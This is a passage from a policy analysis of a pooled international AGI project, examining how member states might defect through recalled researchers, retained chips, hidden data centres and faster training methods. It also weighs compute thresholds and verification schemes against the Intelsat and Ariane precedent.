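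Non-compete clauses have the same weakness, and some places would not enforce them at all. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, treats almost all such clauses as void, so a project with staff there would need a change in the law. Where courts did enforce a one-year clause, a departing state that built a frontier data centre in four months, the record time behind Finke's notice period, would wait another eight months for its experts. But that state's government could cancel the clause on the day it left. Non-compete clauses would work better against private companies, and against researchers who stayed in the remaining member countries.

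### Calling researchers home

If allies could threaten to ban their citizens from American AI projects before a deal, they could use the same ban after joining to get their people back. The project's treaty could include a promise by members not to recall staff. The UN Charter offers a partial model, since it forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. Neither rule would stop a researcher from resigning to work for their own country, or that country from offering a very large salary.

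Travel limits are harder to justify in a project run by democracies. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, though governments may restrict this by law to protect national security. A host that kept foreign scientists from going home would also give their governments a good reason not to send any.

States find it easier to keep people in than to bring them back. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The following month, The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to give up their passports. These limits work on people who live in China. Later that year the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in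 2019, 87 were still at American universities or companies.

That record suggests that many researchers would ignore a recall, particularly if the host offered them and their families permanent residence. In the 1940s, too, nationality was a poor guide to where scientists worked and which country they were loyal to. Piccolo names seven members of the British Mission who had come to Britain as refugees from elsewhere in Europe, including Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Frisch and Peierls's calculations in 1940 persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously.

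If researchers tend to stay where they have settled, who benefits depends on where the laboratory is. An ally that sent fifty experts to a site in California might get twenty back if it left. If the United States left, its own experts would already be at home, and some of the allies' experts might stay with them. Forethought lists access to foreign talent as one reason for the United States to join, and adds that foreign researchers may become nervous about building AGI for a country that would end up completely dominant. A joint project would calm those fears and so bring more foreign researchers to America. Pooling talent there would therefore make it easier for the United States to go it alone and harder for its allies, unless the project spread out its laboratories. As a fallback, MAGIC allows for fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be less secure but would not require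 researchers to move to one site.

### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that human experts stay scarce. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and AGI could presumably replace most of the researchers who built it.

By the 1990s, American nuclear weapons designers had simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the United States. Their skills could not be copied, so a state could acquire them only by hiring these designers or training new ones over many years.

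An AI system that had learned comparable judgement would store it in a file. Anyone who took the file could run as many expert researchers as their chips allowed. If one copy needed eight chips, a departing member with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies day and night, compared with the 19 people Britain had at Los Alamos. The file would be much less useful to a member with few chips. Control of models and compute would therefore matter more than control of people, making joint custody of the model more important and non-compete clauses less so.

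If AI systems devised the best methods, pooling could become easier to maintain, because human staff might no longer understand those methods well enough to recreate them at home. The knowledge would be stored on the project's computers, where the members could encrypt it, divide the key among themselves and record who had looked at it.

One person who remembers the right idea could still do great damage. Forethought describes a scenario in which political leaders take seriously the idea that algorithmic efficiency might improve 100,000-fold within a year. After such a gain, a result that once required 10²⁷ FLOP would require 10²², which a thousand H100s could perform in about seven hours. A researcher who could explain the method would be more valuable to a departing state than Penney was to Britain, but only until AI systems elsewhere found the method too.

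Members might also use the project's AI to prepare for leaving. A government with legitimate access could ask the system to design a national training programme or teach its engineers, without sending anyone abroad or stealing files. Forethought's draft treaty limits how far members' own large models may automate AI research, but it has no rule on what members may ask the project's models to do. The project could refuse requests for help with AI research, but it would have to distinguish them from requests for help with ordinary programming, which uses much of the same code.

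## Banning frontier training outside the project and checking the ban

A coalition that wants its members to depend on a joint project has to restrict what they do with the chips they keep. A member that gives the project its newest data centre but keeps the rest of its chips has given up very little. Its companies can go on training models, its researchers stay in practice, and if it leaves, it may already have a system as good as the project's.

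A ban doesn't bind a state that has left the project, but it affects how close that state is to having its own model when it leaves. If two members each keep 200,000 H100s at home and one goes on training despite the ban, that member can leave with a finished model. The other, which has obeyed the ban and used its chips to serve customers, still has to assemble a team, prepare data and start a training run after it leaves. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two weeks on those chips, but the preparation and failed attempts could take many months. The remaining members could use that time to cut off supplies, offer better terms or get further ahead.

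### Where the proposed thresholds fall

Regulators can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A run ten times larger needs ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP dates from 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the same limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It aims to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, with no exception for a joint project, but it would need much the same checks as an exclusive project. Anthropic has suggested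 a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the milder purpose of deciding which models from large developers governments should regulate.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | What happens above it | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC, MIRI draft | Ban | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Anthropic's advice since June 2026 | Regulation | 10,000 |
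| 10²⁷ | Intelsat for AGI | Approval by the project | 1,000,000 |

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, which makes it hard to tell which models a given compute threshold would cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. The figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

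A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP might have allowed all of those models, and most of them took at most a tenth of that. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the strongest, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a larger successor might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. If Nesov is right, a member of Intelsat for AGI could have run a laboratory as good as Anthropic's throughout 2026 without the project's permission, even though Forethought wants members to ban all frontier training outside the project.

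MAGIC's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP has held up better as a ban, since it would forbid training even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

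Forethought lets the project change its threshold as methods improve and as its staff learn more about what models can do. But the draft treaty doesn't list changing the threshold as a major decision, so the United States could apparently do it on its own. The member best able to go it alone would then decide how much training could happen outside the project. The other founders could argue that changing the threshold amounts to amending the treaty, which is a major decision, and they would be wise to settle that before joining.

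Even a well-chosen compute limit measures what goes into a model, not what it can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP alone would miss some capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said regulators should also look at capabilities and at how fast AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A model trained with better methods has a lower loss for the same compute, so a limit on loss would catch improvements that a limit on FLOP misses. Kaplan is interested in the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect any gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss would also be harder for partners to check from outside, because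 someone has to test the model to measure it, whereas counting a country's chips is enough to estimate the most training it could do.

### A complete share and no reserve

Under an ordinary treaty on AI training, the parties need to know that nobody is carrying out a forbidden run, but how many other chips a state owns matters little. Partners in a pooled project also have to check that each member has contributed its full share and is not keeping a reserve, because a member's ability to go it alone depends on what it could do immediately after leaving.

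Partners cannot check what share of its chips a state has contributed unless they know how many it owns. Suppose a state agrees to contribute three-quarters of its chips, declares 10 million and hands over 7.5 million. If it actually owns 12 million, it has contributed only 62.5% and kept 4.5 million, while its partners think it kept 2.5 million.

A member could also keep a reserve openly, as compute that serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. In its example of a company that has slowed its research, 51% of the compute serves customers. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, and if it kept half of them for customers, inspectors would find nothing wrong. But if those six million could all be used for one training run, the run would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about five days.

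The members could also pool the chips that serve customers, as the IOCCR plan would, or they could let each state keep a declared reserve up to some limit. A limit would probably be easier to agree on, and it would be easier to verify. Partners checking that a state has fewer than a million chips outside the project can tolerate an error of tens of thousands, but they would have to account for every chip to confirm that it has none.

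### Counting chips between the factory and the data centre

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, since inspectors would have few plants to watch besides TSMC's. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Each major bloc could post its own staff in the factories, which would also have security cameras, and the chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging. Members could then compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number arriving at registered sites.

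This could be very reliable for new chips. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow fairly quickly and that a very high degree of assurance is achievable with enough time. The main gap would be a secret factory, but a plant that makes advanced chips is hard to hide. However, the inspectorate and the register do not exist yet, and would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

Sales records don't reliably show where those chips are now. CNAS (2025) collected reports of smugglers who sent Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, using foreign shell companies and labelling shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. That many chips in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about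 a month.

Remote location checks would help, but they are too imprecise to confirm that a chip is in the data centre its owner declared. Nvidia plans to require location verification from "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but has given no start date. Its tracking tool covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is often enough to show that a chip has not gone to another country, but not to rule out a move across town.

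Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that governments could have working in about a year. The checks are meant to enforce American export controls, so, like the Chip Security Act, they would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

### Inspecting the sites that members declare

Counting chips in a data centre needs no new technology. Under a scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), international inspectors would visit each site, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. They could start immediately if governments let them in.

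Governments have reasons to keep inspectors out. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges. Access might be easier among the founders of Intelsat for AGI that already share intelligence, but it would be harder if China joined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification would make each country more confident that the other was keeping its commitments, and so let them cooperate on a wider range of risks.

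Fewer sites would make the inspectors' work easier. In Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would find almost all existing chips and then move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each could send auditors. Scher and colleagues also propose concentrating chips in monitored sites.

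In a pooled project, members' own staff could already be working in the shared data centres and could count the chips there at any time. Only the chips left outside would need inspectors. Pooling more chips would be harder to negotiate, but it would make the ban easier to check because there would be fewer sites to inspect.

### Finding out what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know how many chips are in a building still need to know whether those chips are training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues would start by checking whether the chips are running finished models or training new ones.

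The operator's own records are one source of evidence. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job their chips run, including how long it took and details such as the user, the model and the data. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute before it slows down and 20% afterwards.

The obvious weakness is that the company writes the log. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for slowing research at a company, but it is less reassuring when a government wants to build AGI alone. If the error meant that a member could secretly train on 6% of six million chips meant to serve customers,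 it would have 360,000 chips for training, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in eight days.

Auditors could rely less on the company's word by repeating some of the work. In general terms, they would:

1. Record the data passing between the chips, or a digital fingerprint of it that the operator could not alter later.
2. Choose a small random sample of the jobs.
3. Run those jobs again on machines they trust.
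4. Compare the results with what they recorded. A mismatch would suggest that the chips had been doing something other than what the operator declared.

The technology for checking such a ban is at the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a test system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on ways to monitor chips' power use and wipe their memory. It expects governments to combine such tools with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

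*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let them turn the data centres back on. Partners in a pooled project that started now would face a similar choice about the chips outside it. They could switch the chips off and deprive customers, bring them into the pool, or leave them running and trust the owners' logs.

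### Searching for chips that nobody declared

Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and Plan A expects the rest to be traceable through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 257,000 H100-equivalents, which together could carry out 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days. One state would be unlikely to have them all, but with a tenth of them it would need just under four months, which is still a practical length for a training run. Before Kaplan's disclosure, it was easier to believe that a hidden reserve of that size was too small to matter.

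To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine supply records, compulsory reporting, satellite images and other open sources, electricity use, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Electricity use is a useful clue for large sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. A thousand need only up to 0.7 megawatts, about what a large office building might use.

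Pooling talent would give investigators another way to detect a hidden programme. If most of the people able to manage a frontier training run worked for the joint project, their colleagues would notice when several of them returned to their home countries for no obvious reason. A hidden programme could use less experienced staff, but it would progress more slowly.

An inspector who finds a secret data centre has proved that a state is cheating, but finding an empty warehouse doesn't rule out a data centre somewhere else. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before AI. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet dispute over banning all nuclear tests was about how many times a year inspectors could visit the other side's territory. The Americans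 wanted seven visits and the Soviets offered no more than three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

Seven visits would not achieve much without good intelligence. If a country had a thousand buildings that could hold a secret data centre and exactly one did, seven random inspections would have a 0.7% chance of finding it. If satellite images and informants narrowed the list to 20, the chance would be 35%. Members of a joint project would therefore depend heavily on their intelligence agencies. The United States has the best agencies and also the most cover for a secret data centre. Smaller partners might have to take its word about everyone else and have little way to check the United States.

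If the world's stock of AI compute grew at the rate assumed earlier and members tracked every new chip, hidden old chips would fall from 1.5% of the total to about 0.24% within two years. Aarne and Petrie make the related argument that some compute would probably always go unregistered, but not enough to matter for the most powerful models.

Estimates of how big a hidden programme might be are still guesses. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A commenter on *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million. The plan's defenders reply that even a programme of that size would progress slowly because it would have a tiny fraction of the open projects' compute. That reply is good if a departing member has to overtake a joint project working at full speed, but much weaker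 if the project has paused for safety or if a fixed amount of compute is enough to build AGI.

backslashN thought Anthropic's disclosure was "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute, and another commenter concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its authors hoped. Nesov was less worried. He estimated that methods discovered in 2026 reduce the compute needed for a given model by about a factor of three, so a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0. For now that takes 100,000 H100s for a month, which is difficult to hide though perhaps not impossible for a large state.

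### Scattered training and later improvements

A developer can divide a training run among many sites so that no single site looks large enough to break the rules. Doing this on ordinary devices seems impractical at frontier scale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model and used specialised AI chips in different places. The same post cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. Even a government powerful enough to do that could not do it secretly.

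The answer is less reassuring for lower thresholds. If frontier scale is 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of it is 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already in the range where Scher and colleagues would require approval. A state could also split a run among a few medium-sized data centres instead of millions of phones. Partners would need to count all the chips each member controls, wherever they are, and treat linked sites as one.

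Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by teaching it new skills through reinforcement learning, letting it work longer on each problem, or giving it better tools. A compute limit that counted only the main run would miss these improvements. Members could count all the compute used to develop a model, including later rounds of training, but some improvements use very little compute.

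For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. They would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Interviewers might notice that a government had hired a suspicious group of specialists, but they could not be sure what those specialists were thinking about. A joint project would have a further problem, because it would pay researchers to do the work it forbade elsewhere, and some of them would eventually go home with what they had learned.

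Plan A instead makes all AI research public, so that governments can see what is happening. backslashN points out that this is safe only while monitors cover every group of chips big enough to exploit the published methods. A pooled project could keep its methods secret from outsiders, but a member that planned to leave would already know many of them.

### Lowering the threshold

If better methods let a smaller training run produce the same model, members can lower the threshold. The IOCCR plan requires them to do this, and Forethought and Scher et al. would allow it.

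A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would affect almost nobody except the largest developers. A threshold of 10²⁵ would affect any company that could use 10,000 H100s for a month, and 10²⁴ would affect start-ups and universities that could use 1,000 for as long. Under the MIRI draft's approval rules, a hospital group might need a permit to train a model on its own scans with a dozen H100s for a month.

People who only use AI would lose less. Scher and colleagues would let them keep today's applications, so they would miss out mainly on better models that developers would otherwise have trained. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers. That exemption would become harder to justify if training methods kept improving. If training a frontier model took a hundredth of the compute, then by Plan A's figures a developer would need to link only 0.05 to 0.1%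 of the world's phones and computers. Members would then have to monitor people's own devices or accept that developers could use them to evade the ban.

A lower threshold is also easier to break in secret. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, a state would need to hide a million H100s, but to exceed 10²⁴ it would need to hide only a thousand. Members would lower the threshold only when small runs had become more valuable, so states would also have more to gain from these harder-to-detect violations.

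Each cut to the threshold would change what members had agreed to. With a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, a state with 10,000 H100s could train freely, because its chips would take eight years to reach it. At 10²⁵, it could train for only a month before it needed the project's approval. Before joining, it would want to know how far the threshold could fall and who would decide. A promise never to lower the threshold might make it more willing to join, but might also attract a state that planned to keep a national programme just below the threshold.

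## How fast a surrendered solo option grows back

A government that quits a pooled project with a small stock of chips will be weak only temporarily. Training methods improve, so the same chips can produce a better model each year, and the government can also buy or make more. How long it stays weak depends on how much compute it keeps and how quickly that compute becomes more productive.

Suppose a leaver keeps a share s of the project's compute. Its effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by what current methods get out of them, then grows by a factor g each year. After t years, the leaver can do s × gᵗ times as much as the project could on the exit date. Once that figure reaches 1, it can repeat the project's work of that date, which takes:

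t = ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 6, a leaver with 5% of the project's compute needs about 20 months, and one with 1% needs about 31. The delay grows slowly as the leaver's share shrinks, so the partners would have to cut that share from 5% to 0.25% to double the 20 months.

The formula assumes that the leaver knows everything the project knew on the exit date. If the leaver's methods were a year out of date, it would need an extra year, unless returning staff could fill the gap. The formula also assumes that the leaver trains for no longer than the project did, but a leaver willing to train for longer could finish sooner. On a twentieth of the chips, a one-month training run would take 20 months without better methods. With g at 6, the leaver could wait seven months for better methods, train for another seven, and finish after 14.

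### How much methods improve in a year

The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The paper put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single capability scale. It then used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. It attributed the remaining improvement in frontier models to better methods.

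Ho and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a yearly factor of 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family they used. At 50, a member that left with 5% of the compute would reach the old frontier in nine months, while at 1 it would never get there without more chips. When they looked only at the models with the best methods of their time, their central estimate rose to 9.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate a much lower figure of 2.1 a year for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and extrapolated to larger ones. Most of the gain came from switching to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more in large training runs than in small ones, so the biggest developers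 benefited most. A member that leaves with few chips might therefore improve more slowly than the project it left. But the largest Transformers in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress.

Even a company's own measurements could mislead a government that was planning to leave. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, which suggests that efficiency rose 3.3-fold. At the old size, though, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. At that lower yearly rate, a leaver with 5% of the compute and no new chips would need 39 months rather than 30 to make up the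 shortfall through better algorithms. Davidson thinks the correction is usually small, and mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

Some of the improvement is available to anyone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year. A departing member could get this much without stealing anything from the project. The project's own data might help more, and the member could copy it far more easily than it could teach its staff to use a new method.

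### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, which could make g larger than past estimates suggest. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, probably mostly because of AI.

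Capability depends on chips as well as methods, so progress in methods must have sped up more than progress in capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before. That would cut the times in the formula to between a third and a half of their earlier values. If methods were improving sixfold a year, doubling that pace gives a g of 36, because they would improve sixfold every six months.

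| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Leaver keeps 25% | Keeps 5% | Keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 22 months | 48 months | 74 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 9 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 8 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 36 | Sixfold gain at twice the pace | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss also show a sudden speed-up. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. But larger training runs also reduce loss, so these figures do not show how much of the change came from better methods.

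Both accelerations have less dramatic explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. A measurement problem is also possible. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

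OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to explain it, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none.

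How quickly a leaver would recover depends partly on what caused the speed-up. If it came from a training technique, a government could copy the technique and improve at the new pace. If it came from AI doing research, the government would also need a strong model and enough chips to run many copies of it. The project would have both, so its methods could improve faster than the leaver's. METR saw evidence about the cause that Anthropic kept out of the published report, so METR's judgement deserves more weight than guesses from public data. Partners that count on a 20-month delay should therefore plan for less than a year.

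### The old frontier and the new one

A leaver that reaches the old frontier matches what the project could do on the exit date, but the project has improved since then. If both improve sixfold a year and neither buys chips, a leaver with 5% of the compute will have 1.8 times the project's original effective compute after two years, while the project will have 36 times. The leaver will still have 5% of the project's effective compute and will still be 20 months behind.

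Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same pattern among companies. Better methods and cheaper chips let more developers reach a given level of performance, but also let the biggest developers reach higher levels, so the leaders stay ahead.

In a race, the gap between the leaver and the project usually matters most. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small lead can bring a large reward when one side gains only by beating the other. The 20-month delay would then be enough to deter a member from leaving, provided the project kept working at full speed. If the project stopped for safety on the exit date, the leaver in the example would be 80% ahead of it after two years. The old frontier also matters more if useful performance has a ceiling, because a leader close to the ceiling gains little from further improvements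 and others can catch up.

The date that matters for safety is when the leaver can build something dangerous, even if the project can build something better. Suppose the project discovers that its newest model could help people make biological weapons. A leaver with 5% of the compute could have a similar model 20 months later. The project could use its lead to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues think this could work well against cyberattacks but are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one had helped create.

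### Slowing the leaver down

Secrecy about methods would lower the leaver's g. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and researchers who change employers. Companies have also become careful about sharing evidence of their progress. Kaplan writes that they rarely share data on pretraining loss, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

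If secrecy limited the leaver to 2.1-fold improvements a year while the project kept improving sixfold, a leaver with 5% of the project's compute would need four years to reach the frontier as it stood when it left. After two years it would have only 0.6% of the project's effective compute. A ban on large training runs might slow the leaver further. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods look unimpressive in small runs, so researchers who could not do large ones might never discover them.

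Secrecy cannot stop a leaver from buying chips, though. If the leaver's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent world sales, and its methods improved sixfold, its effective compute would grow 15-fold. If it started with 5% of the project's compute, it would reach the old frontier in 13 months instead of 20.

The partners would therefore have to keep renewing the pooling. To hold a member 20 months behind, they would have to keep its outside chips at 5% of the project's as both stocks grew. If a fixed amount of effective compute is enough to build AGI, they would have to reduce the member's outside chips every year. To keep a member with a million chips of its own this year from getting any closer to AGI, they would have to limit it to about 167,000 next year and 28,000 the year after. Lowering the training threshold would serve a similar purpose, but the member would still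 own the chips.

### Building a chip industry under export controls

A state that cannot buy chips has to make them, which takes much longer than improving its methods. China has faced this problem since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to it. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a relatively advanced processor from a Chinese factory. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at the Dutch company ASML, had built a prototype of the type of machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells such machines. The prototype could generate the required light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

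China can make progress like this and still fall further behind. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, Huawei's output could fall from under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028. If those were shares of total compute, g were 6 and both sides had equally good methods, the gap would grow from about 22 months to 31. This could happen even if Huawei increased its output every year, because Nvidia would be increasing its own faster.

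China's government set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the US export controls. The controls then gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips even when Nvidia's were better, and those sales help pay for improvements. A member that left an AGI project and then lost its chip supply would have the same reason to support its own manufacturers. It might build a data centre in months but wait years for domestic chips to fill it, so for the first few years it would depend mainly on better methods and the chips it had kept.

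### Rival satellites and American rockets

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model for AGI, also tried to keep members from building rivals. When the negotiations began, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and controlled the rockets that could launch them. European governments considered threatening to build a competing system but realised they could not build one, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They signed interim agreements in 1964 that did not allow regional systems. The United States got about 60% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

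In return, the Europeans won a promise to renegotiate later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. Members also got free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which could help them build the alternative they lacked. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and let members set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat about technical compatibility and economic harm. Intelsat could only make recommendations, so European members regained the legal freedom to compete before they had a reliable rocket of their own.

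France and West Germany had already begun work in 1967 on two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* says a primary motive was to improve Europe's long-run position in aerospace technology relative to the United States. France also wanted regional networks to counter American dominance of Intelsat, according to AAAR (2014), a French account of the programme. The satellites were supposed to launch on a European rocket, Europa II. *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* describes how engineers had to adapt the satellites to an American Delta rocket after European governments cancelled Europa II.

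American officials knew that this dependence gave them leverage. In a declassified memo in the National Archives, one official worried about agreeing to launch a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat. If the Europeans, and "particularly the French", believed the United States had agreed to this, the US would have no grounds for refusing to launch a European regional system. US policy on helping other countries with launches was restrictive in 1965, loosened later in the decade, and tightened again under President Nixon in October 1972.

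NASA launched the first Symphonie satellite in December 1974 and the second the following August. According to Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *bittersweet symphonie* (2024), a post on a personal blog, the condition for launch was that the satellites serve only as a demonstration, to protect the American monopoly. They carried educational broadcasts to India and Africa, among other things, but could not compete commercially with Intelsat.

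### Whether the conditions led to Ariane

European ministers approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. It first flew in December 1979, and in March 1984 it launched a satellite for Intelsat. NZPA-AP's *Shuttle 'unfair' to Europeans* reported at the time that this was Ariane's sixth success in eight flights. After the decision to build Ariane, Europe took more than ten years to go from depending on American rockets to selling launches to the organisation that had once forbidden it to compete.

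Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that Hubert Curien, who had headed both the French and the European space agencies, thought the experience with Symphonie sharpened Europe's desire for independent access to space and so helped bring about that decision. The blog itself goes further and says the American conditions led to Ariane.

That explanation is too simple. Ministers approved Ariane more than a year before the first Symphonie flew, so any effect must have come from what Europeans already knew or feared about American policy. European governments had also started a joint rocket programme in the early 1960s, before the restrictive American directive of 1965. They wanted a rocket for industrial reasons and prestige as well as to launch satellites.

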